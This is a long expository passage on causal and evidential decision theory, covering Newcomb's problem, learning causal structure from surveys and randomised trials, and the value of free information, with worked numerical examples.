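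Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write CDT in this notation. Let *s* be the hidden state of the world, which the agent cannot see and its act does not influence, and let *e* be what the agent gets:

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) × P(e | s, a)

EDT uses P(s | a) where CDT uses P(s), just as it used P(K | A) where CDT used P(K). The difference also affects what data an agent would need. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that an agent could estimate EDT's probabilities by watching similar agents face the same problem. It could estimate CDT's probabilities if an experimenter assigned acts to such agents at random and the predictor could not foresee the assignments.

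### From Glymour and Meek to structural equations

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek used graphs to argue that philosophers had misdescribed the dispute over Newcomb's problem. They thought that both sides could calculate expected utility with conditional probabilities, as EDT does, and that the disagreement was over what to condition on. An agent might condition on the event of taking one box, or on an action that brings this event about. If this action is a separate cause of the event and is unconnected to the agent's disposition, it gives no evidence about the forecast, and an agent who conditions on it will take both boxes. On this view, CDT's supporters differ from EDT's in believing that a decision is an intervention.

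Pearl went further and held that agents should regard themselves as intervening in every genuine decision. He avoided the name "causal decision theory" because he didn't want to suggest that any noncausal theory could guide decisions. Hitchcock extended Glymour and Meek's proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) to stranger cases, such as decisions made with the help of a crystal ball. He also recommended that both sides use causal models to make explicit what they assume about the causal structure of a problem.

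In the most recent restatement, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) replaces the probabilities on the graph with *structural equations*, which compute each variable from its parents and an "error term" that stands for all its other causes. An agent is then a particular set of values for the error terms. Sjölander also adds two variables to the graph, one for the decision theory that the agent follows and one for the agent's model of the situation. These variables allow the agent's beliefs to differ from the facts, a distinction that Sjölander thinks earlier authors left vague.

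Sjölander then asks which theory a policymaker should promote to maximise average utility. If the agents' models are correct, and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts, CDT does at least as well as EDT. A new rule, "personal decision theory", does at least as well as any other. Under this rule, agents maximise their own utility, whereas under Sjölander's version of CDT they maximise a population average. If smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, everyone who follows this version of CDT smokes, while only the 60% smoke under the personal rule. But Lewis's formula already uses the agent's credences about its own case, so the new rule is closer to standard CDT than its name suggests. Sjölander suspects that some authors already meant the personal rule.

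In Newcomb's problem, the theory an agent follows may also influence the forecast. Sjölander finds that CDT then does better than EDT only if switching agents from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the usual prizes this ratio is 0.001, so even a slight effect on the forecast favours EDT. This result concerns which theory to instil in people before the predictor examines them. A causal decision theorist can accept it and still hold that an agent should take both boxes once the money is in place.

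### Can an agent treat its own act as an intervention?

An agent facing Newcomb's predictor knows that its disposition influences its choice, so it may not be able to regard that choice as coming from outside the graph.

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, argues that whether an agent can treat her decision as an intervention depends on the case. In one example, Moriah wants to make her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is normally a sign of fatigue. But Moriah's decision doesn't depend on her iron levels, so she can treat it as an intervention and ignore the correlation.

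If the predictor cannot be wrong, nothing can change the agent's choice independently of what the predictor examined, since otherwise the forecast would sometimes be wrong. Stern concludes that this agent can't regard itself as intervening and should take one box, as EDT recommends. The same can be true when the predictor is sometimes wrong. For example, the predictor might be right 95% of the time and fail only when the air pressure fluctuates, which the agent doesn't control.

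Schwarz objects to making CDT depend on such interventions. A robot's program might fully determine its choice, and the predictor might err only by misreading the program. The choice would then have no independent cause, but the robot would still have a decision to make. Random electrical fluctuations in a person's muscles might also occasionally make the person take one box. These fluctuations would technically count as interventions, although the person has no control over them.

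Schwarz's objections are strong against Glymour and Meek's version, in which the intervention is a real event that the agent conditions on. They are weaker against the do-operator, because deleting a factor doesn't require such an event. If agents always act on their disposition and the predictor misreads 5% of them, the probability of the million under do(A = one box) is still 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. Stern notes in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that the do-operator can be understood as a special kind of supposition. An agent can know that its act has causes and still ask what the act would lead to if everything it doesn't influence stayed the same.

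The original dispute about Newcomb's problem is whether this is the right supposition to act on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel held that even a perfect predictor makes no difference, because a one-boxer is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes.

### Sequences of acts

Everitt and colleagues extend the theory to an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again, for a fixed number of steps. Let *h* be the history of its acts and observations so far. The value of an act is the expected utility of the next observation plus the value of continuing from there:

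V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h′, a′)]

Here h′ is the history after *a* and *e*, and a′ is the act that the agent would then choose by the same rule. The agent can work backwards from the last step. It computes the probabilities as follows:

P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

The history includes the agent's own past acts, so these count as evidence about the hidden state, but the act under evaluation does not. In one of the paper's examples, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose that 80% of infected people would pet it, that 20% of uninfected people would, and that the agent's credence in being infected is 0.5. While deliberating, the agent uses 0.5 for both options, so it pets the kitten if it would enjoy doing so. Afterwards, its credence in being infected is 0.8, and it may have good reason to pay for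 a doctor.

EDT splits into two theories when extended in this way, because an agent can treat either its next act or its whole plan as evidence. Suppose the agent can see a doctor before it meets any kitten. If it treats its whole plan as evidence, it takes its intention not to pet kittens as a sign that it is healthy and skips the doctor. If it treats only its next act as evidence, it sees the doctor. CDT has one extension, because future interventions provide no evidence about the present.

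The sequential rule also lets an agent prepare for a predictor. Everitt and colleagues imagine a contract that costs $300,000 and obliges the signer to pay $2,000 if they take both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its forecast. Once the agent has signed, taking one box is $1,000 better than taking both, so a reliable predictor will put $1 million in that box and the agent will leave with $700,000 instead of $1,000. If the predictor has already made its forecast, signing would waste $300,000.

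### One graph or several?

A graph with its probabilities gives the chance of each outcome under each act, so it can serve as one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. An agent who is unsure of the causal structure needs several graphs and a credence in each. Stern therefore adapts Lewis's formula:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(do(A) & K)

Each K is now a graph paired with a set of chances. An agent that considers two graphs, with two possible sets of chances for each, has four hypotheses.

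The smoker in Stalnaker's letter needs two graphs, one in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer and one in which smoking causes cancer. Suppose that half the population smokes, and that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. Both graphs can fit these figures. With smoking worth 1 and cancer worth −10, they give different values:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| A gene causes both | −4 | −5 |
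| Smoking causes cancer | −7 | −2 |

In the first row, the chance of cancer is 0.5 whether or not he smokes. If he gives the two graphs equal credence, smoking is worth −5.5 and abstaining −3.5, so he should abstain. He should smoke only if his credence in the second graph is below 1/6.

Evaluating the act within each hypothesis before averaging can change the result. Schwarz, developing a point of Stern's, describes an agent who is certain that intervening to smoke has no influence on cancer, but is unsure of the chances. The chance of intervening and the chance of cancer are both 0.9 on one hypothesis and both 0.1 on the other. The agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, so its credence in cancer is 0.5. If it conditions on intervening, its credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and its credence in cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Under Glymour and Meek's method,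 this higher credence would count against smoking, although the agent is certain that smoking has no influence on cancer. Stern's formula avoids this by weighting each hypothesis by the agent's unconditional credence in it.

Stern's hypotheses can be much less detailed than Lewis's, because they need to cover only the variables the agent considers relevant, provided that these include every common cause of any two of them. The two kinds of hypothesis also don't correspond one to one, since the single graph above covers both of Lewis's hypotheses about Newcomb's problem. Schwarz first suggested splitting the graph into two models, each assigning probability 1 to a different forecast, which would make interventions unnecessary. Schwarz partly withdrew this suggestion in a later post, *IDT again*, because standard causal models don't allow arrows that make no difference to the probabilities.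 If the forecast is certain, the arrow leading into it makes no difference.

Many presentations, especially in computer science, avoid these complications by giving the agent a single graph. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent starts with an accurate model, because they study problems of planning, not of poor modelling. Sjölander's main results also require the agents' models to be correct, and Stern's paper on exotic choice considers only agents who are certain of one causal hypothesis.

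The simplification is reasonable for comparing what CDT and EDT recommend, but it can make CDT look unable to learn. Conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1, so if an agent is certain of a graph with no arrow from its choice to the forecast, no number of correct forecasts will convince it that there is one. This results from the agent's certainty, not its decision rule, and an EDT agent certain of the same graph could not give it up by conditionalising either.

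An agent can have a lot to learn even with a single graph. For instance, the hidden state in Everitt and colleagues' model could include whether a drug works. The agent would then revise its credence that the drug works as it saw whether patients recovered.

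## What does the theory prescribe when the causal structure is uncertain, and how does evidence change that?

The smoker in Stalnaker's letter doesn't know whether smoking causes cancer (the *causal hypothesis*) or a gene causes both smoking and cancer (the *gene hypothesis*). Half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. Let *q* be his credence in the causal hypothesis. If we weight the earlier values of each act by his credences, smoking is worth −4 − 3*q* and abstaining is worth −5 + 3*q*.

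Smoking is therefore better by 1 − 6*q*. The 1 is the pleasure of smoking, which he gets on either hypothesis. The 6 is the expected loss from smoking if it causes cancer, since it adds a 0.6 chance of losing 10. So under CDT, he should smoke only if *q* is below 1/6.

He should consider how much he would lose by being wrong, as well as which hypothesis is likelier. At *q* = 0.3 he thinks the gene is probably to blame, but he should still abstain, because he would lose much more by wrongly blaming the gene than by wrongly blaming smoking.

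Stern designed his version of CDT for agents who are uncertain about the causal structure. Someone who is unsure whether smoking affects cancer can't use a rule that works only with states the agent knows to be causally independent of its acts. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) gives Stern's approach a mathematical foundation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Pearl stated a causal version of this result for agents who know the causal structure, and the 2019 paper extends it to agents who don't.

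*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) also averages over possible causal structures and examines when uncertainty about them matters to a decision. This uncertainty matters to the smoker because the two hypotheses rank his options differently. If he were choosing between two equally harmful brands of cigarette, he could ignore *q*.

### Evidence that changes the outlook but not the advice

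The gene hypothesis covers two of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, since the smoker may or may not carry the gene. Suppose half of all people carry it, and 90% of carriers and 10% of other people smoke. The gene hypothesis then matches the cancer rates if the gene raises the chance of cancer from 0.125 to 0.875.

| | Credence | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer | *q* | −7 | −2 |
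| The gene causes both, and he has it | (1 − *q*)/2 | −7.75 | −8.75 |
| The gene causes both, and he lacks it | (1 − *q*)/2 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

Suppose *q* is 0.1 and a test shows that he has the gene. If the gene is equally common under both hypotheses, the result doesn't change *q*, but it moves all the credence in the bottom row to the middle row. The value of smoking drops from −4.3 to about −7.7, and the value of abstaining from −4.7 to about −8.1. Smoking is still better by 0.4, and only evidence that changes *q* could change the advice.

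### Surveys and trials

Cooper and Yoo (2013), in *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data*, set out how to learn a causal structure by conditionalising. The agent starts with a credence in each possible graph, multiplies it by the probability of the data on that graph, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two hypotheses it is easier to use *odds*, the credence in one divided by the credence in the other:

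new odds = old odds × (probability of the data on the causal hypothesis ÷ probability of the data on the gene hypothesis)

Suppose first that the smoker reads a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to smoke. On the causal hypothesis, the probability that a random participant smokes and gets cancer is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. On the gene hypothesis, it is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 for carriers plus 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 for everyone else, which is also 0.4. The other three combinations of smoking and cancer also have the same probabilities under both hypotheses. Each participant's data therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and even a survey of a million people would not change *q*.

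Now suppose researchers toss a coin to decide who smokes. Cooper and Yoo handle such cases by removing the arrows into the variable the experimenter sets, as the do-operator does. The gene no longer affects who smokes, so about half of each group carries it. On the gene hypothesis, the chance of cancer is 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5 in both groups. On the causal hypothesis, it is 0.8 for the assigned smokers and 0.2 for the assigned abstainers.

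| Participant | Probability if smoking causes cancer | Probability if the gene does | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned smoker, cancer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Assigned smoker, no cancer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Assigned abstainer, cancer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Assigned abstainer, no cancer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

If the smoker starts with *q* = 0.1, his odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Here is what happens as he hears about three assigned smokers in turn:

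| Latest news | *q* | Smoking minus abstaining | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | 0.40 | Smoke |
| Cancer | 0.15 | 0.09 | Smoke |
| Cancer | 0.22 | −0.33 | Abstain |
| No cancer | 0.10 | 0.39 | Smoke |

The advice changes twice, although he uses the same rule throughout. More data would make the advice steadier. Starting from 0.1, *q* rises to 0.84 if eight of ten assigned smokers and two of ten assigned abstainers get cancer, and falls to about 0.001 if five in each group do.

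Cooper and Yoo point out that real experiments may be unsafe or unethical, and that a patient may decline the treatment a trial assigns. They deal with refusals by adding the experimenter's wish to the graph as another possible cause of what the patient does. Suppose half of the participants ignore the coin and do as they like, and that this has nothing to do with the gene. A case in which someone is assigned to smoke, does so and gets cancer then multiplies the odds by only 1.33, because some such people would have smoked anyway. The smoker would need three of these cases, instead of two, before he should abstain.

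An agent who follows EDT and starts with the same credences would learn the same thing about what causes cancer from any of these trials, ending up with the same *q*. But if it takes its own smoking to be evidence about its genes, it values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2 on both hypotheses. In this example, it therefore abstains whatever *q* is, while the choice of the agent who follows CDT depends on *q*. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also points out that, under EDT, smoking is bad news whether it causes cancer or only indicates a gene that does.

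### Two senses of "fixed"

Egan (2005) writes in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* that under CDT we should do whatever has the best expected outcome, holding fixed our "initial views about the likely ...". Readers could take this often-quoted description to mean that an agent must keep the causal beliefs it started with, which would rule out learning what causes what.

Egan's explanation of the formula makes clear that an agent who follows CDT uses the same causal beliefs to evaluate every option. Susan, the smoker in his example, uses one set of beliefs to work out the value of both smoking and abstaining. These beliefs are "initial" in the sense that she has them before she supposes that she will perform either act.

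Lewis's formula uses the same credences to evaluate every option in a decision, but it doesn't require the agent to keep those credences for later decisions. On Monday, the smoker uses *q* = 0.1 for both options and smokes. On Tuesday, he hears about the two assigned smokers with cancer. On Wednesday, he uses *q* = 0.22 for both options and abstains.

Egan thinks it can be a mistake to use the same credences for every option, since an act may be evidence about what it would cause. That objection concerns a single deliberation and gives no reason to think that someone who follows CDT must ignore a clinical trial.

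### Hypotheses with no credence

The simplest limit of conditionalisation is that it cannot raise a credence of zero. If the smoker gives the causal hypothesis a credence of zero, his odds are zero and stay zero however many times he multiplies them by 1.6. Cooper and Yoo's method has the same limit, since it considers only graphs to which the agent gives some credence before seeing the data.

A very small credence, by contrast, can rise past 1/6. If *q* starts at one in a thousand, 12 favourable cases in a row are enough. If it starts at one in a million, 26 are enough.

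Philosophers' examples often stipulate facts that prevent the agent from learning what causes what. In Stern's version of the smoking problem named after the statistician R. A. Fisher, an oracle tells the agent that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Stern thinks it would then seem irrational for her to give any credence to a causal graph on which smoking causes cancer. If she gives it none, conditionalising will never lead her to believe that smoking causes cancer, whichever decision rule she follows.

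An agent can be harmed by having no credence in a hypothesis, even one he has never thought of. Suppose that the truth lies between the smoker's two hypotheses: smoking raises everyone's chance of cancer by 0.3, and the gene explains the rest of the correlation. In a trial, about 65% of assigned smokers and 35% of assigned abstainers would get cancer. With 300 participants, 195 of the results would multiply his odds that smoking is to blame by 1.6, and the other 105 would multiply them by 0.4. Together, they would divide the odds by about 96. Even if he began with *q* = 0.5, he would become almost certain that the gene was to blame, and he would smoke. But the extra risk would lower his expected utility by 3, while the pleasure would raise it by only 1.

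He might notice that neither of his hypotheses fits, since 65% is far from both 80% and 50%. But conditionalising won't introduce the missing hypothesis, because it only redistributes credence among the hypotheses he already takes seriously. The same is true of anyone who learns only by conditionalising, whatever decision rule they follow.

### Structures that fit the same data

The survey couldn't change *q* because the two hypotheses gave every possible result the same probability. Lungu, Dhir and colleagues study this problem in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) for two quantities, A and B, that may be connected by a straight-line relationship with random noise. The noise follows a bell curve, and the agent doesn't know how large it is. For every version of the hypothesis that A influences B, some version of the hypothesis that B influences A fits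 every set of observations equally well.

The paper proves that if A and B are connected, an agent who keeps observing them will become certain of the connection but not of its direction. Its credence in each direction settles at a value that depends on its priors. If A and B are unconnected, observation alone will show this.

The smoker could get stuck in a similar way. So far, each of his hypotheses has specified exact cancer rates. Suppose he instead splits his credence of 0.1 in the causal hypothesis equally between a strong version, with rates of 80% and 20%, and a weak version, with rates of 60% and 40%. His gene hypothesis still predicts 80% and 20%. A large survey finds 80% and 20%, which rules out the weak version, so *q* drops to about 0.05. Further surveys won't change it. The drop results from how he split his credence beforehand, and *q* could have risen for someone who split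 it differently.

Lungu and colleagues show that when the data include interventions on A or B, the agent's credence in the right causal direction approaches 1 exponentially fast. If the intervention is small compared with the noise, ordinary observations also help the agent tell its effect from normal variation. Lungu and colleagues also note that observations alone can sometimes reveal the direction, for example if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve.

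Another option is to measure more variables. In Vassend (2022), *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, the gene in the smoking story is a *confounder*. Among people who all have the gene, or who all lack it, smoking and cancer are uncorrelated if the gene hypothesis is true. A survey that included a genetic test could therefore succeed where the first survey failed. Suppose that on the causal hypothesis the gene affects smoking but not cancer. Observing one smoker who lacks the gene and gets cancer would then multiply the odds of the causal hypothesis by 0.8 ÷ 0.125 = 6.4. This would raise *q* from 0.1 to about 0.42, enough to change the advice.

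A survey can also hide a real cause. Stern describes a gene that makes people smoke and also protects them from cancer. If the two influences balance exactly, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate, even though smoking is harmful. Here is one way that could happen, if half the population has the gene, and 80% of carriers and 20% of others smoke:

| | Chance of cancer if they smoke | Chance of cancer if they don't |
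|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lacks the gene | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Half of smokers and half of non-smokers get cancer, so a survey without a genetic test shows no correlation between smoking and cancer. But smoking raises everyone's risk by 30 percentage points. A randomised trial would reveal this, because 65% of the people assigned to smoke would get cancer, compared with 35% of those assigned not to.

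Even after an experiment, several causal structures may remain possible. Researchers don't always know which variables an intervention has changed, or how. *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* (Mascaro and Castelletti, 2023) develops a method for experiments of this kind and finds that they may only narrow the possibilities to a group of causal graphs that fit the data equally well.

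None of these calculations uses the agent's utilities or decision rule, so two agents with the same priors and data will be unable to tell the same causal structures apart, even if one follows CDT and the other EDT.

### An agent's own choices as data

So far the smoker has learned from other people, but agents also learn from what happens after their own acts. *Playing against Nature* (2018) describes a decision-maker who starts with credences about causal models, acts, sees the result, revises the credences and acts again. Learning this way is difficult because the agent's choices may have hidden causes, as other people's do.

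The example extends to repeated choices if a headache replaces cancer and stress replaces the gene, with all the numbers unchanged. The smoker decides each day whether to smoke, and half of his days are stressful. If he smokes when he feels like it, he smokes on 90% of stressful days and 10% of calm ones. His diary will show headaches on 80% of the days when he smokes and 20% of the days when he doesn't, whether smoking or stress causes them. The diary is like the survey, but with him as the only participant.

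He could easily misread the diary by treating his choices as if he had made them by tossing a coin. Suppose he has headaches on eight of ten smoking days. If he multiplied his odds by 1.6 for each headache and by 0.4 for each day without one, *q* would rise from 0.1 to 0.43, when it should have stayed at 0.1.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls the opposite mistake *self-delusion*. In one example, a computer program has studied many smokers' diaries, in which smoking is a sign of stress, and must now choose whether to smoke. It decides to smoke based on its own calculations, but then treats this decision as another diary entry and concludes that today is probably stressful. If it believes that stress causes the headaches, it now expects one with probability 0.8. The right figure is 0.5, because stress did not influence its decision.

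The paper's solution is to treat the program's acts as interventions, so the program can learn from their effects but not from the acts themselves. This approach is correct when the hidden fact doesn't influence the act. In the kitten example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite influences whether the agent pets a kitten, so the agent is right to treat having petted one as evidence of infection. To learn correctly from its own behaviour, an agent needs a reasonably accurate view of what causes that behaviour.

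An agent can also change what causes its actions. The smoker could toss a coin every morning to decide whether to smoke, which would make his diary the record of a randomised trial. Or he could do the same thing every day, whatever his mood. If he smoked daily, he would expect headaches on 80% of days if smoking causes them and 50% if stress does.

An agent who follows CDT may do this without trying. With *q* = 0.1, smoking is better by 0.4 on both stressful and calm days, so it smokes every day. If it gets headaches on the first two days, *q* rises to 0.22 and it stops. It keeps learning after it stops smoking, because each day without a headache multiplies the odds by 1.6 and each day with one multiplies them by 0.4. This assumes that stress doesn't affect its utilities. If it enjoys cigarettes more when it is stressed, its choices may depend on stress, and it should record its stress levels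 along with its headaches.

Confounding is a problem for any agent that learns from its own behaviour. The decision rule doesn't change what a given diary shows, but it can change what the agent does and therefore what the diary records. At *q* = 0.1, an agent that follows EDT and sees smoking as a sign of stress would abstain from the start. It would learn just as quickly in this example, because days without smoking are as informative as days with it. In other situations, only one option produces evidence, and an agent that never chooses it will not get that evidence.

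## Does causal decision theory give an agent a reason to find out?

An agent often has to choose whether to gather the evidence it could learn from. CDT usually favours gathering it, because agents with more information tend to make better choices.

Take the smoker again, with a credence of 0.3 that smoking causes cancer and 0.7 that a gene causes both.

| | Smoking causes cancer (0.3) | A gene causes both (0.7) | Expected utility |
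|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −7 | −4 | −4.9 |
| Abstain | −2 | −5 | −4.1 |

If he has to choose now, he should abstain, which has an expected value of −4.1. Suppose he can first read the results of a trial large enough to settle the question, and that reading them does not lower the value of either option. If the trial shows that smoking is to blame, he will abstain and get −2. If it shows that the gene is to blame, he will smoke and get −4. Before reading the results, he therefore expects 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × (−4) = −3.4. The difference of 0.7 is the *value of information*, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses.

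### Why free evidence doesn't lower expected value

The value of free information is never negative, given some assumptions discussed below. Leonard Savage proved a version of this theorem in 1954, and I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched it in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Let *e* stand for a possible result of looking. The two values to compare are:

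- Choosing now: max over A of Σₑ Σ P(e & K) × V(A & K)
- Choosing after looking: Σₑ [max over A of Σ P(e & K) × V(A & K)]

The inner sums run over the hypotheses K. The formulas differ only in where "max" stands. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all the results, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result. The agent that looks can't expect to do worse, because it could always do what it would have done without looking. It expects to do strictly better if some result with a positive probability would make a different act better than the one it would have chosen without looking.

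Evidence has no value to an agent if it can't change what the agent does. Suppose a smoker's credence that smoking causes cancer is only 0.1, so he currently smokes. If he hears about one person assigned to smoke in the trial, he will go on smoking whether or not that person got cancer, so the news is worth nothing to him. But if he hears about two and both got cancer, he should stop. He gives that outcome a probability of 0.289, and abstaining would then be better than smoking by 0.33, so hearing about both people is worth about 0.095. A smoker who considered each case separately, forgetting that he could hear about another later, would assign no value to either.

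Ramsey assumed that the agent can adjust its act by small amounts, as with the dose of a drug. In his setting, any change in the relevant credence changes the best act, so all relevant evidence has some value.

Skyrms explains the assumptions behind the theorem. One is that investigating something does not change it. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. Another is that the agent expects to respond sensibly to what it learns. A prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of every experimental result has no reason to want experiments.

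However, the agent needn't learn by conditionalising, as long as it trusts its future opinions. This means that its current credence in a claim, on the supposition that it will come to have credence x in that claim, is x. Ulysses doesn't trust the opinions he will have after hearing the sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he thinks they will still be dangerous. So it makes sense for him to avoid hearing the song, or to have himself tied up.

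The theorem also doesn't support gathering information forever. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and postpone its decision. If it always took the information, it would never act.

### Does the theorem hold for CDT?

Good's proof weights each state by the agent's credence in it, without supposing any act. CDT weights dependency hypotheses the same way. Skyrms shows that the proof carries over to his own version of CDT if two conditions hold. First, the result of looking must not change how much the agent values any outcome. Second, given an act and a hypothesis K, the result must not change the chances of the outcomes. The second condition holds if the agent has described its hypotheses properly, because each K is meant to fix those chances.

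Skyrms concluded that the theorem holds for CDT in general, but Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, shows that CDT can recommend turning down free evidence when looking is itself evidence about something the agent can't influence. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, works through a simplified version of Maher's example and credits Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius with showing that CDT never recommends turning down free evidence in the remaining cases.

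### Professor Finkelstein's boxes

A volunteer in Professor Finkelstein's psychology experiment sees a black box and a white box, each containing a coin. She may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. If she wins, she gets 50 cents (utility 1). If she loses, she pays $1 (utility −2). So the bet is worth taking only if her credence in heads is above 2/3.

Before she decides, she may look in the white box for free. But Finkelstein has already predicted whether she will look, and if he expected her to, he left the black box's coin heads up. Looking can't turn the coin over, but it is a sign that the coin shows heads.

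The volunteer starts with a credence of 0.5 that the black box's coin shows heads, and thinks she is equally likely to look or not. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz first supposes that Finkelstein is 60% reliable, so the volunteer's credence in heads is 0.6 given that she looks. If she then sees heads in the white box, her credence rises to 0.8, and if she sees tails, it falls to 0.4. She will bet only if she sees heads. For these figures to be consistent, the white box's coin must show heads with probability 2/3 if the black box's coin shows heads, and 1/4 if it shows tails.

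CDT doesn't let her count looking as evidence when she is deciding whether to look, so she uses the credence of 0.5:

U(look) = 0.5 × 2/3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/4 × (−2) = 0.083

If she doesn't look, she won't bet and will get 0. So at 60% reliability she should look.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz then raises the reliability to 90% and calculates that looking is worth about −0.78. This calculation keeps the later credences of 0.8 and 0.4, which can't be right, because no average of them equals 0.9. If we instead keep the probabilities for the white box's coin, her credence after looking will be 0.96 if she sees heads and 0.8 if she sees tails:

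| Reliability | Credence after seeing heads | Credence after seeing tails | What she will do | Value of looking under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.4 | Bet only after heads | 0.083 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.8 | Bet either way | −0.5 |

Both credences in the bottom row are above 2/3, so she will bet no matter what she sees. Always betting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 by her present credence of 0.5. CDT therefore recommends against looking, even though looking is free, so Dziurosz-Serafinowicz's conclusion still holds after the correction.

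The volunteer refuses to look because looking would lead her to accept a bet that she now considers bad. Once she has looked, she will treat that past act as evidence, like anything else she has learned. If she could make herself bet only after seeing heads, looking would be worth 0.083 to her even at 90% reliability. Maher proves that CDT never recommends against free evidence when the agent can control its later choices.

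This exception is narrow. It applies to the smoker's choice to read about the trial only if reading about trials is itself a sign of having the gene, and a strong enough sign to change what he does later.

### Would ratifiability help?

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes adding a rule to CDT that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it is still the best option when the agent supposes she has chosen it. In the 90% case, if the volunteer supposes that she looks, her credence in heads is 0.9. Looking is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and not looking is worth 0, so looking is ratifiable.

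The paper proves that looking at free evidence always is. The proof is similar to Good's, but it uses the agent's credences on the supposition that it looks. After each possible result, the agent will choose the act that is best by its new credences. By those credences, this act must be at least as good as the one it would have chosen without looking. Averaging over the results preserves the inequality.

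The proof requires the agent to trust its future credences, as in Skyrms's more general version of the theorem, and to know afterwards whether it looked. The agent must also predict what it will choose later and reason backwards from that prediction. Looking must not change the value of any outcome. The final choice must not be evidence about the states, which excludes problems that end with a choice like Newcomb's.

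Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also assumes that looking is evidence about the states and that not looking isn't. These assumptions conflict if the agent is sure to do one or the other. If looking raises the volunteer's credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.6, and she is equally likely to look or not, then not looking must lower it to 0.4. The proof works without the assumption about not looking, but Dziurosz-Serafinowicz needs it to argue that not looking isn't ratifiable in the 60% case. On that assumption, looking would still be worth 0.083 on the supposition that she doesn't look. With a credence of 0.4, looking would be worth about −0.03, so not looking is ratifiable too.

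In the 90% case, the rule also permits both options. If the volunteer supposes she won't look, her credence in heads is 0.1, and looking would be worth −1.7. The rule therefore removes CDT's prohibition on looking without giving her a reason to look. If she chose between the two ratifiable acts by their ordinary causal expected utilities, she still wouldn't look.

### Paying not to know

EDT would recommend looking in Finkelstein's experiment, because looking is worth 0.7 given that she looks. But EDT has the opposite trouble with a version of Newcomb's problem that Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. In this version, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1 not to. The predictor has foreseen both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take.

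An agent that follows EDT knows that it will take both boxes if it learns what is in the opaque one. Once it is certain of the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes gets $1,000 more. If it doesn't learn the contents, it will take one box. With a predictor that is 95% reliable, EDT's values for taking one box and taking both are again $950,000 and $51,000. The agent should therefore pay up to $950,000 − $51,000 = $899,000 to avoid learning the contents, if it has the money and values each dollar equally. An agent that follows CDT will take both boxes whether or not it knows the contents, so the information is worth nothing to it and it won't pay to avoid learning them.

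Isaacs and Levinstein don't consider this the worst case for EDT, because the agent pays to stop its later self from making a choice it now thinks is bad. The volunteer could defend her refusal to look in the same way. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, discusses a similar example by Ian Wells, in which an EDT agent pays to limit its later options. Arif Ahmed objected that the comparison with CDT is unfair, since the two agents have different evidence about how they will choose later. Weatherson isn't persuaded, because CDT and EDT agents also have different expectations about their choices in the original Newcomb's problem, which EDT's defenders use to compare them.

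In Isaacs and Levinstein's preferred example, no later choice is at stake. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, they flash a red or green light. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time.

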